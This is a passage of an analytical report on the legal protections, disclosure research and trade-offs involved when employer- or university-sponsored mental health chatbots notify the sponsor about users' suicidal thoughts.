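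Reliable information justifies a medical examination only if it gives the employer a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will prevent the employee from doing the essential parts of the job or make the employee a "direct threat". Under the EEOC's test, a direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm to the employee or other people that no reasonable accommodation can reduce to an acceptable level. The agency weighs how long the risk will last, how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how soon it might happen. The evidence must concern this employee's present ability to do this job safely, so a general belief that suicidal people are unstable would not count.

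An employer would find it hard to show that an accountant with passive suicidal thoughts poses a direct threat if her work is fine, because nothing about her job makes the harm more likely. The case is much clearer for a crane operator who has told a clinician that he may drop a load on himself. The employer could take him off the crane at once and then ask for an examination limited to whether he can work safely. It should also consider whether he could do other work in the meantime.

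In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the EEOC regulation that lets employers treat a danger to the employee alone as a direct threat. The ADA regulations for universities define a direct threat as a danger to others only, which gives a suicidal student a better argument against exclusion than a suicidal employee has. The compulsory-leave disputes at Stanford and Yale show how hard it can be for a student to use that argument during a crisis.

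The ADA allows an employer to discipline someone for poor performance even if a medical condition is the likely cause and the employee won't discuss it. An employee who suspects that a chatbot alert led to a bad review would have to prove it, and usually has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC.

### Utah, Illinois and Nevada

Utah has the most direct rule against sponsor notification. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, suppliers of mental health chatbots may not sell to or share with any third party a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. The exceptions, which do not include employers or universities, are for a health care provider who requests health information with the user's consent, a health plan if the user requests it, and contractors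 the chatbot needs to work.

The law protects anyone who uses the chatbot while in Utah, including employees and students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that an earlier state agreement about a mental health chatbot for students helped shape the law.

A vendor might try to classify the employer as a contractor that helps the chatbot function, but it would then have to handle the data as if HIPAA applied. The law covers only generative AI, so a chatbot limited to prewritten replies is not covered. The 2025 text has no explicit exception for emergencies. Read literally, it could stop a vendor from giving an ambulance crew the user's name, though legislators almost certainly did not intend this. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500.

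Illinois and Nevada mainly regulate who may provide therapy, which protects confidentiality less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. It bars them from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

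The Illinois law does not exclude employees, but a vendor might argue that a benefit for one company's staff is not offered "to the public". The vendor could also describe the chatbot as coaching or self-help. The act's confidentiality rule covers licensed professionals' records and people's communications with those professionals, so it does not clearly protect a message that only software has processed. The ban on detecting mental states could discourage a licensed therapist from using a suicide classifier, while an unlicensed wellness app could keep using one.

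Nevada's AB 406 took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The law, as quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, bars companies from offering AI specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. It also bars them from claiming, explicitly or implicitly, that AI can provide such care. The ban covers systems available to any "person in this State", which includes employees. But a vendor that complies by calling its product a wellness coach may move the product outside HIPAA's coverage, and the user's messages could then have less protection than a therapy client's.

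Other states may follow Illinois. In January 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, described a Pennsylvania bill with many similarities to the Illinois law.

### California and Washington

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act applies to both vendors and employers. Since 2023, it has treated many companies that offer mental health apps as health care providers, which generally need a patient's authorization to disclose medical information. An employer that receives such information must keep it confidential and may not punish an employee for refusing to authorize its release. If a company negligently releases someone's information, that person can claim $1,000 without proving any loss.

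The act lets providers share information for treatment, so a vendor could tell paramedics what the user wrote. It has no clear exception for telling an employer that someone is suicidal. When an employer has specifically asked in writing for an employee's health care and paid for it, the provider may describe limits on the employee's fitness for work but not their medical cause, so a vendor relying on this provision still couldn't mention suicide. The provision suits a fitness-for-duty examination better than a chatbot.

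The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to see and delete data that larger businesses hold about them, and to limit some uses of sensitive data. It has fully covered employees since January 2023. However, it exempts medical information protected by HIPAA or the state's medical confidentiality law, and it doesn't apply to most universities. For these tools, the Act is mainly useful against employers, which might have to show an employee an alert in her file.

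California also has a law, SB 243, on companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Some mental health chatbots probably fit this definition, and the law does not exclude those that an employer provides. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Users harmed by a violation can sue. The law does not require operators to tell a sponsor about a user's suicidal thoughts.

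Washington's health data law appears stronger than California's, except for employees. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) generally requires separate consent to collect and to share health data that a service doesn't need, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. But the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* excludes "an individual acting in an employment context" from its definition of "consumer."

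An employee who types a message about a divorce while at home at midnight could fairly say that she was acting as a private person, but her employer could reply that she had the app only because of her job. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Washington to Pass Benchmark Privacy Protections for Consumer Health Data* that it was unclear how courts would draw this line, or what the exclusion means for an employer that obtains an employee's data from a vendor. The act doesn't exclude students in this way, but it exempts data that FERPA governs. People with a valid claim can sue for damages. One of the first suits under the act, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, not employment.

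Laws on workplace monitoring and AI offer some further protection. Since 2022, New York has required employers to warn staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use, but the warning doesn't stop the monitoring. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions about matters such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. An employer that used a chatbot's risk score to help decide whom to lay off could violate that law. It would be harder to catch a manager who remembered the chatbot's alert and let it influence the decision. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have restricted employers' reliance on automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

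### Whether a court can obtain the conversation

Messages not shared with an employer during a crisis may still reach it later through a lawsuit. An employee who sues for discrimination might have to hand over relevant chats, and her employer might demand them from the vendor. HIPAA allows covered vendors to comply with a court order, and with a subpoena if certain safeguards are in place. Privilege is a stronger defense than HIPAA because it lets someone keep a conversation out of court even when it is relevant.

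The Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege in federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which involved employer-provided counseling. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot and killed a man and then attended about 50 sessions with a licensed clinical social worker employed by the village where she served. The man's family sued and sought the notes from those sessions. The Court held that the notes were privileged, because therapy depends on trust and people would speak less freely if a court could read what they said. It refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against privacy case by case, since patients could not then predict whether their words would stay confidential.

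In a footnote, the Court suggested that the privilege would have to give way if a therapist could prevent serious harm to the patient or others only through disclosure. Such an exception would allow an emergency call without making every later conversation available to a court.

In *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, extended the privilege to EAP counselors who were not licensed therapists. The counselors were trained to draw out painful personal information and to connect employees with treatment, and the court thought employees would be less willing to seek help if those conversations could be disclosed in court.

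A chatbot user can make the same argument, because an EAP chatbot may also be the first step toward treatment and its users reveal the same kinds of information. But the EAP staff in *Oleszko* had a counselor's training and a duty of confidentiality, and *Jaffee* was about licensed professionals. Justice Scalia's dissent in *Jaffee* observed that people also take their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and that no privilege covers those conversations. A court could easily treat conversations with a wellness chatbot the same way.

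In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York rejected a related claim, holding that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose what users typed. Neither point settles whether conversations with a mental health chatbot would be privileged, but both would weaken the claim of a user whose vendor employs no therapist and reserves the right to inform her employer.

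The user's legal position is better if the chatbot is part of a therapist's treatment. Grow Therapy's clients, for example, have a therapist who can normally see their conversations with the chatbot, so a court might treat it much like a questionnaire from the therapist. Messages to a stand-alone wellness app are not connected to a therapist's treatment in this way.

An employee can also lose privilege if she sues her employer for emotional distress. The claim makes her state of mind part of the case, and many courts then allow the employer to see at least some of her therapy records. Judges disagree about how much distress she has to claim before she loses the privilege. If her conversations with an AI tool were not privileged at all, she would have to argue that they are irrelevant or ask the judge to limit who can read them. A message saying that she had thought about ending her life would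 probably be relevant to a claim for distress.

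## Whether people hold back when a sponsor might be told

An employee who suspects that her employer could learn what she tells a chatbot can protect herself by holding back in three ways. She may never open the chatbot (avoidance). She may talk about poor sleep or a difficult manager but leave out that she has thought about dying (concealment). Or she may tell the chatbot everything, trigger an alert, and then use it less or not at all (dropping out).

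If people avoid a chatbot, it has few users. Concealment is harder to notice, because a chatbot with many users and few reported crises looks successful. Only people the software has already flagged drop out, but this small group includes some of those in most danger.

A vendor can't tell from its own records whether users are doing better or censoring themselves. If an employer starts receiving alerts and the number of alerts falls from 20 to 12 the next year, its staff may be happier, or some may be keeping quiet about their distress.

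Self-censorship also depends on what users believe their sponsor can learn, which may differ from what the contract allows. Users who wrongly think their employer reads everything may hold back even from a chatbot that never tells anyone. Those who never read the line in Wysa's policy about informing "your Institution" have no reason to hold back, but their consent to that disclosure is also the weakest.

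### The nearest experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how sponsor notification affects what users disclose to an AI mental health tool. Researchers could tell some users, chosen at random, that their employer or university might learn of a crisis, tell the others that it would not, and compare what the two groups disclosed.

The nearest study concerns privacy promises in general. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress, sleep and study pressure. A random half read that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect mental health data, and not use identifiable information for unrelated purposes. Their willingness to use it averaged 3.83 on a five-point scale, compared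 with 3.38 for the others.

This is modest evidence of avoidance. The students never used a chatbot, and the researchers, who work in China, measured students' willingness to use one, not what they would tell it. They also compared making a promise with saying nothing, but the important comparison is between a promise and a warning. A university could keep every one of these promises and still receive a student's name in a crisis, since it could argue that preventing a suicide is not an "unrelated purpose."

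The remaining evidence is less direct. Interviews and surveys about workplace programs cover a setting relevant to this report, but they record what people say they fear rather than what they disclose. Studies of soldiers and police officers do measure disclosure, but only on questionnaires.

### What employees say

*Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization* (Siddiqui, Mencia Ledo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with workers who had never used an EAP, half of them in Canada and half in the United States. One American worried about what a chatbot would do with her words and "whether this is being reported to my employer." She was the only participant to raise confidentiality about AI in particular, but others had similar doubts about EAPs in general. One would have preferred an independent service, although most EAPs are already independent. Another thought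 he would have to ask his supervisor for access.

The researchers also sorted 295 interview quotes by topic. About 12% concerned mistrust of confidentiality or fear of the employer's reaction, while 24% concerned not knowing what an EAP was or what it offered. These are shares of quotes, so a few talkative participants could have shifted them, and they don't show how many people avoided EAPs for each reason. Some of the researchers work at TELUS Health, which sells EAPs.

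A larger German study suggests that privacy matters to employees but is seldom their main concern. Sevov, Huettemann and colleagues (2025), in *Employee Preference and Use of Employee Mental Health Programs*, began with 15 interviews, in which nine people named data protection and privacy as a barrier. They then surveyed 1,134 employees, chosen to match the German workforce in age, gender and education. A quarter said trustworthy data protection would encourage them to use a program, making it the third most common answer. But privacy was not among the five most common barriers. The top two were having to pay (38%) and lack of time (29%). About 26% said feeling forced to take part would put them off.

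Sevov and colleagues also asked 230 employees whose employer offered a program whether they had used one in the past year, and 55% said they had. The share was higher for digital programs (62%) than for others (44%). Fear of the employer evidently doesn't keep most German employees away. However, most of these programs aimed to prevent problems, and an employee can take a relaxation course from her employer without disclosing suicidal thoughts. High use is therefore little evidence about whether employees conceal such thoughts.

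Trust in the employer may also matter. Employees who rated their company's leadership and teamwork well were more willing to use a program, scoring 4.61 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.99 for the rest. The gap was larger than the one between younger and older employees. This is consistent with people holding back from employers they distrust, though good employers may also advertise their programs better.

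The most comprehensive review, *Factors Influencing the Initiation and Continued Engagement of Digital Mental Health Tools* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), covers digital mental health tools of all kinds, and only one of its 22 studies examined an AI chatbot. Privacy or confidentiality came up in 15 of the studies. Two of these reported concern that an organization might see users' data, and seven described anonymity or confidentiality as an attraction of going online. A study counted toward the 15 even if only a few participants mentioned privacy, so the figure does not show that two thirds of people are put off.

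Employees sometimes worry that the colleagues sitting near them will notice them using a mental health tool. Carolan and de Visser (2018), in *Employees' Perspectives on the Facilitators and Barriers*, interviewed 18 British workers whose employers offered an online stress program. Several liked that they could get help without colleagues knowing. But everyone who used the program did so during working hours, and one woman in an open-plan office felt that people could see her screen. Another would not tell her employer which parts of her job caused her stress, because she expected to be seen as someone who couldn't cope and to lose her chance of promotion.

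In *Promoting employee wellbeing and preventing non-clinical mental health problems in the workplace* (Coppens, Hogg and colleagues, 2023), 65 specialists from nine countries also thought that employees worry about confidentiality, discrimination and their careers when they consider such programs. This evidence is secondhand, since the specialists were describing other people's fears.

People's stated fears about privacy are a poor measure of how they behave. An employee who tells an interviewer that she distrusts her employer may still use its chatbot at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake. Others may leave out their most serious problems when they use the chatbot, even if they would never mention privacy in a survey.

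### What soldiers and police officers disclose

American soldiers fill in a health questionnaire when they return from deployment, and their answers go on their military record. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) describes a survey in which 1,712 soldiers from one infantry brigade agreed to answer similar questions anonymously at about the same time. On the anonymous survey, soldiers were two to four times as likely to report depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts or an interest in getting help. Of those whose anonymous answers suggested depression or PTSD, about 20% said they had not felt comfortable answering the official questionnaire honestly.

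Warner, an army doctor, told Fox News that soldiers worry about "the impact of seeking help on their career" (*Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*). The comparison between the anonymous survey and the official questionnaire is imperfect, because almost a third of the soldiers invited to take the anonymous survey didn't complete it, and those who did may have been more troubled than the rest. The official questionnaire also differed in two ways at once, since it identified the soldier and could lead to consequences.

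A British study that mainly varied whether respondents were identifiable found that people held back much less. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed British military personnel in Iraq. They alternated two versions of a questionnaire, so that 315 people answered anonymously and 296 gave their contact details. The anonymous group reported more symptoms of PTSD and was more likely to agree with three statements about stigma. But the two groups reported common problems such as depression and anxiety at similar rates.

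Anonymity also made almost no difference to how people viewed mental health care. About 26% of the anonymous group doubted that a visit to a professional would stay confidential, compared with 25% of the group that gave contact details. Although people in the second group could be identified, the British questionnaire was not the army's official screening. Comparing the two studies therefore tentatively suggests that people care less about being identified than about what happens as a result, but the two armies differ in many other ways.

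Anestis and Green (2015) tested the effect of consequences more directly in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*. They gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. One was part of a risk protocol, and participants knew that their answers to it could lead to a referral. The other was not part of the protocol. On the protocol measure, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the other.

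Those percentages correspond to roughly 47 people who reported suicidal thoughts on the measure with consequences and 74 who reported them on the safer one. Of the 74, 61.5%, or about 45, denied suicidal thoughts on the measure with consequences. Of the 47, 39%, or about 18, denied them on the safer one. Fear can't easily explain those 18 answers, which probably reflect differences in wording, carelessness or a change of mind. The same factors could explain some of the 45 denials, so we can't conclude that all 45 people were hiding something.

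If similar errors occurred in both directions, the number who concealed suicidal thoughts out of fear was closer to 45 − 18 = 27. The prospect of a referral would then have reduced reports by about 36%, which is still a large effect. Anestis and Green also didn't vary the order of the two measures, so some of the difference could come from which one the soldiers saw first.

Police officers concealed somewhat less on average. *Mental health screening amongst police officers* compares serving officers' answers to the same questionnaire, given once by their employer and once anonymously by an independent organization. The officers disclosed about three quarters of their symptoms to their employer. The share was under 65% among constables and senior constables, who are low-ranking officers with less power.

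Officers with the most severe symptoms were the most likely to under-report them. If chatbot users behave the same way, sponsor notification would lead the people it is meant to find to understate their symptoms. However, some of this pattern may be a statistical artifact, because people who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score lower on another, regardless of who sees their answers.

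Researchers can also look for concealment in answers to questions that don't mention suicide. Anestis, Mohn and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Potential Underreporting of Suicide Ideation Among U.S. Military Personnel*, used answers about hopelessness and a lack of belonging to predict which of 497 military personnel had suicidal thoughts. About 10% of those who denied such thoughts gave answers typical of people who have them. They may have been concealing suicidal thoughts, or they may have felt hopeless without being suicidal.

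Soldiers and police officers carry weapons, and their employers can take them off duty for a mental health problem. Most office workers have less to lose, so they might conceal less. But concealment is also easier with a chatbot, because users can often just not mention suicidal thoughts, while a soldier has to give a false answer on an official form to hide them.

### Pilots and therapy clients

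Airline pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose both the certificate and their income because of a diagnosis. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots. About 56% had avoided some health care because they feared losing the certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire. The pilots were volunteers, and the questions covered all health care, so the figure for mental health alone could be higher or lower. Few sponsors have as much power over a user as the aviation authority has over a pilot, though a university may come close with an international student.

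People also hide suicidal thoughts from therapists, who have no power over their jobs. In *Lying in Psychotherapy* (2016), Blanchard and Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients, and 31% said they had been dishonest with a therapist about suicidal thoughts. For *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"* (2020), they asked 66 clients who had concealed such thoughts why they did so. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame and embarrassment also mattered, but less.

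Nearly half of these 66 clients said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. Many thought that even mild suicidal thoughts could get them committed, which is seldom true. Clients might therefore disclose more to a therapist who explained what does lead to hospitalization, or to a chatbot whose vendor explained what triggers an alert.

But explaining a rare consequence also reminds people of it. *Effect of informed consent on veteran disclosure of suicidality and risk factors* raises the possibility that ordinary consent procedures make veterans more hesitant to talk by making them think about unlikely outcomes, such as losing their firearms. A first screen that says "we may tell your employer" could likewise frighten away people whose messages would never have triggered an alert. An honest notice may reduce disclosure somewhat, and how much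 probably depends on its wording.

### After an alert

Dropping out is the least studied form of self-censorship. Vendors must know how many users return after an alert, but no published figures on sponsored chatbots seem to exist.

The closest evidence concerns a much harsher experience, involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. For *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth and young adult trust and help-seeking in pathways to care*, Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been through it. Many trusted mental health professionals less afterward, and some had become unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings. A phone call from an occupational health nurse is far less frightening, but the interviews make it plausible that people who get an unwelcome response say less the next time.

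Even good figures on how many users drop out would be hard to interpret. A user who leaves after an alert may feel betrayed, or may have started therapy and no longer need the chatbot. Some chatbots, such as Grow Therapy's, stop the conversation after an alert, so the user may also have had no choice.

### Why people confide in machines anyway

There is also good evidence that people tell machines things they wouldn't tell a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 adults talk with an animated on-screen interviewer, telling some that it was fully automated and others that a person was controlling it. Participants who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose, did less to make a good impression, and showed more sadness. What they had been told mattered more than whether a person was actually in control.

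Lucas and colleagues then tried such an interviewer with people who could face consequences for disclosing symptoms. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), 29 service members back from a year in Afghanistan reported more symptoms to the animated interviewer than on either the official health questionnaire or an anonymous version of it. A larger group of current and former service members showed a similar difference, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

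The animated interviewer didn't report to the army, and service members could talk to it without affecting their records. The experiment therefore shows that people open up to a friendly machine when what they say has no consequences. It doesn't show that soldiers trust a machine more than the army, or what they would have said if the interviewer had been able to alert their commander.

Studies of ordinary chatbot users have the same limitation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT at least once a week for emotional support. Some kept confiding in the chatbots despite privacy worries because the alternatives were too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing. One said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot." Others didn't want to be the friend who always has a problem.

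Some people confide because they misunderstand the risk. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. The recruitment materials omitted the word "privacy" to avoid attracting people unusually concerned about it. Participants mistakenly believed that laws such as HIPAA protected these conversations as they protect sessions with a therapist. Their openness therefore shows little about how they would behave if they knew someone could be told what they said.

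The most informative survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), covered 202 American adults who had recently had serious mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most had not turned to AI for lack of any other care. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

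About 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease said nobody would be there to watch him if they were hospitalized. For people like this, part of a chatbot's appeal is that confiding in it doesn't lead anyone to intervene, and an alert to the sponsor would remove that appeal.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three options involved crisis resources or a handoff to a person, and the other three continued the conversation. The researchers subtracted one set's average rank from the other's, so that a positive score meant a preference for resources or a handoff. The score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among people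 with at least two signs of high risk.

The people most likely to trigger an alert were therefore the least enthusiastic about being passed on, although on average they weren't against it. Opinion was most divided about connecting the user to a person immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. No option involved an employer or university, which would presumably have been less popular than a crisis line. The survey included only people who already confided in AI, so it left out anyone who had been too worried to try.

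Young adults who helped design an automated text-message service for suicide prevention had similar concerns. In *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults*, one wanted to know that what they shared "would not be traced back to me or reported to someone." Others felt writing a safety plan by text gave them more control over the plan.

### Embarrassment and consequences

These findings are compatible because people keep quiet for two reasons. One is embarrassment, which includes shame and the wish not to burden others. The other is fear of what the listener might do. A chatbot reduces embarrassment because it can't be shocked or tired. It also lets people avoid being seen in a waiting room. The psychiatrist Elspeth Ritchie points out in Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* that when a mental health clinic has its own waiting room, "a soldier's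 presence there betrays his diagnosis."

A chatbot reduces people's fear of consequences only if it doesn't pass on what they say. Suppose a student hides her suicidal thoughts from her roommate because she is ashamed, and from the dean because she might lose her place in the dormitory. With an ordinary chatbot, she has neither worry. If the chatbot alerts the dean, she is spared the shame but could still lose her place, and if she understands this, she may tell it no more than she would tell the dean.

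The two reasons seem to carry different weight with different people. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 49% gave an interpersonal reason, such as not wanting to be a burden, as their main reason for turning to AI, and only 6% gave distrust or fear of the care system. Among Blanchard and Farber's clients, fear of consequences was the most common reason. The difference may partly reflect who was studied, since the clients had all hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist, whereas many people in the survey had none to hide.

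Notification could also make some people more open. A user who wants someone to step in but can't bring herself to ask might tell a chatbot because it will pass the message on. About a fifth of the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey put an immediate human connection first, so this group may not be small, though probably fewer of them would want that human to be their employer.

Users probably disclose fewer suicidal thoughts when they know a sponsor might be told. The National Guard and police studies suggest that disclosure falls by between a quarter and a third, but the British study found little effect on some problems, and none of these studies involved a chatbot. The drop is likely to be small among employees who have secure jobs and trust their employer, and much larger among people who could lose a career or the right to stay in the country.

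### An experiment that would settle the question

A vendor that serves many employers could test whether people hold back by randomly assigning workplaces to different rules for handling a crisis. In every workplace, a clinician employed by the vendor would contact users in danger and call an ambulance if necessary, so nobody would go without help. In one group, the sponsor would never learn who the user was. In another, a designated occupational health nurse would also receive the user's name, and in a third, human resources would receive it.

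The chatbot's first screen would explain in plain words who would be told, and the explanation would have to be true. A few days later, researchers would also ask users who they think would be told, because a finding of no effect might otherwise only mean that users had not read the screen.

An ethics committee might refuse to approve a study that sends users' names to human resources. But some employers may already have contracts that allow human resources to receive them. The vendor could ask those employers to turn notification off at randomly chosen sites, which would test the same question without taking anything away from users.

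To detect concealment, researchers need to know who has suicidal thoughts, including people who don't tell the chatbot. An independent university team could survey all employees before anyone hears about the chatbot. Each person would invent a code and enter it in both the survey and the chatbot, so the team could match the answers without names. The team would then follow everyone who reported suicidal thoughts in the first survey. Comparing only people who later triggered an alert would be misleading, because the prospect of notification changes who triggers one.

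Suppose each group contains 100 people with suicidal thoughts. Without notification, 40 of them sign up and 30 of those tell the chatbot. With notification, 32 sign up and 16 tell it. If those 32 had been as open as those who signed up in the first group, 75% of them, or 24, would have told the chatbot. Avoidance therefore accounts for 6 of the 14 lost disclosures, and concealment accounts for the other 8. Researchers could measure dropout with a later survey of who had stopped using the chatbot and whether they had found other help.

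The experiment would have to be large. Suppose notification reduced the share of users who report suicidal thoughts from 9.4% to 6.0%, as the prospect of a referral did in the National Guard. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.094 × 0.906 + 0.060 × 0.940) ÷ (0.094 − 0.060)² ≈ 960.

That formula assumes that the researchers assign individuals at random. It would be better to assign whole workplaces, because colleagues talk, and a rumor that the chatbot reports to human resources would soon reach people in the other groups. But people in the same workplace tend to resemble each other, so each additional user there adds less information. With 200 users per workplace and a correlation of only 0.01 between colleagues, the researchers would need about three times as many users (1 + 199 ×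 0.01), or roughly 2,900 per group. If one employee in ten signs up, the vendor would have to offer the chatbot to about 29,000 people in each group. Most universities couldn't do this, but a vendor as large as Lyra Health could.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat the study by Zhang and colleagues with a different message. Some students would read that the chatbot never gives the university anyone's name, and others that it may do so if it detects a risk of suicide. Both groups would say what they would tell the chatbot in several situations. A few thousand students would be enough, and the results could be ready within months. But students who imagine being suicidal may not know how they would behave if they were.

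The full experiment could also show why people hold back. If users disclosed less when human resources received names but not when the nurse did, the cause would be the recipient's power over the user's job. If disclosure fell equally in both cases, users would seem to object to anyone at work knowing. If users understood the rules but disclosed just as much under all of them, fear of the sponsor would be a much weaker objection to notification than its critics suppose.

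## Whether notifying the sponsor does more good than harm, and the alternatives

Some users will probably hide suicidal thoughts if their sponsor might learn of them. Notification could still save lives overall if it prevents more deaths among users who disclose than it causes by keeping others silent.

### What only a sponsor can do

Suppose a graduate student alone in a university laboratory at nine in the evening writes that she is going to kill herself tonight. A vendor's clinician in another city can phone her and call an ambulance. But the university knows which building she works in, has a security officer two minutes away and can lock the chemical store. Speed matters because most people who die by suicide plan it only very briefly, according to earlier research cited in *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). Knowing her building matters too, because responders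 can't always find the person. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) presents figures from the US crisis line 988 in which they failed to do so after about one dispatch in seven.

A sponsor can also change what is making someone desperate. It can cancel a deadline or move an employee away from a bullying manager, which a counselor cannot do. And a sponsor sees the person most days, which helps because many people never act on a referral. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom a national crisis line had referred to care. When researchers phoned them about two weeks later, only 42% had followed through.

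If an employee dies after a chatbot detected the danger, the family may blame the employer for arranging not to be told. After the MIT case, a university may be legally safer not knowing that a student is in danger, but few parents would accept that as a reason.

These are good reasons to tell a sponsor that has something specific to do, but weaker reasons for a standing rule of reporting every crisis to human resources or a dean. The security officer needs to know where the student is, but the dean doesn't need to hear anything that night. If the student later wants more time for her thesis, a clinician can request it on medical grounds, with her permission and without mentioning suicide.

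### What happens after an alert

Nobody seems to have published figures on what happens to users after a chatbot alerts their employer or university. The nearest evidence comes from crisis lines that sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent, and from software that monitors schoolchildren.

Crisis lines rarely send help against a caller's wishes. Drapeau, who works for the organization that runs 988, counted nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023 to centers that reported on imminent risk. Centers sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Counselors classed 66,209 calls as involving imminent risk and sent help against the caller's wishes on about a quarter of those, or 0.8% of all calls. But practice has varied a lot. In a 2007 sample of four centers, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so the response may have depended partly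 on which center answered.

Talking is often enough to avoid a rescue. In one study that Drapeau summarizes, counselors handled 491 imminent-risk calls and judged that about 39% no longer needed one because the danger had fallen. But counselors can also be too reluctant to send help. Researchers who listened in on crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress, and counselors sent emergency services to only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counselor made no attempt at a rescue, which led the network to write guidelines on imminent risk.

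None of these figures show whether the people who got an unwanted ambulance were better off for it. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* mentions research that found fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched. The finding is encouraging but concerns the whole service, which is mostly conversation. The systematic review found only two randomized trials of crisis lines.

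Many callers dislike forced help. In a Trans Lifeline study, nearly 90% of participants did not want contact with emergency services and 80% did not want to go to the hospital, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024). These participants may be unusually critical, because Trans Lifeline runs a hotline that does not send unwanted help and published the study in *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report that campaigns against sending it. Who responds also matters. *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* found that people described police responses as overwhelmingly negative but were mostly positive about specialist crisis teams.

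The most worrying evidence concerns involuntary hospitalization, which can follow notification. Emanuel and her colleagues studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom emergency physicians had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Some physicians hospitalize more readily than others, and patients are assigned to them more or less by chance, so the researchers could estimate the effect on patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release. Hospitalization raised these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%.

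The findings are preliminary, come from one county, and don't apply to people whom every physician would hospitalize. But MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* reports that judgment calls made up about 40% of the county's involuntary hospitalizations. An alert based on a few typed sentences could easily lead to one of these judgment calls. Hospitalization also reduced employment and earnings, which may partly explain the harm. An employer that knew about the crisis could prevent some of this damage by keeping the job open, or it could make the damage worse.

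### Alerts about schoolchildren

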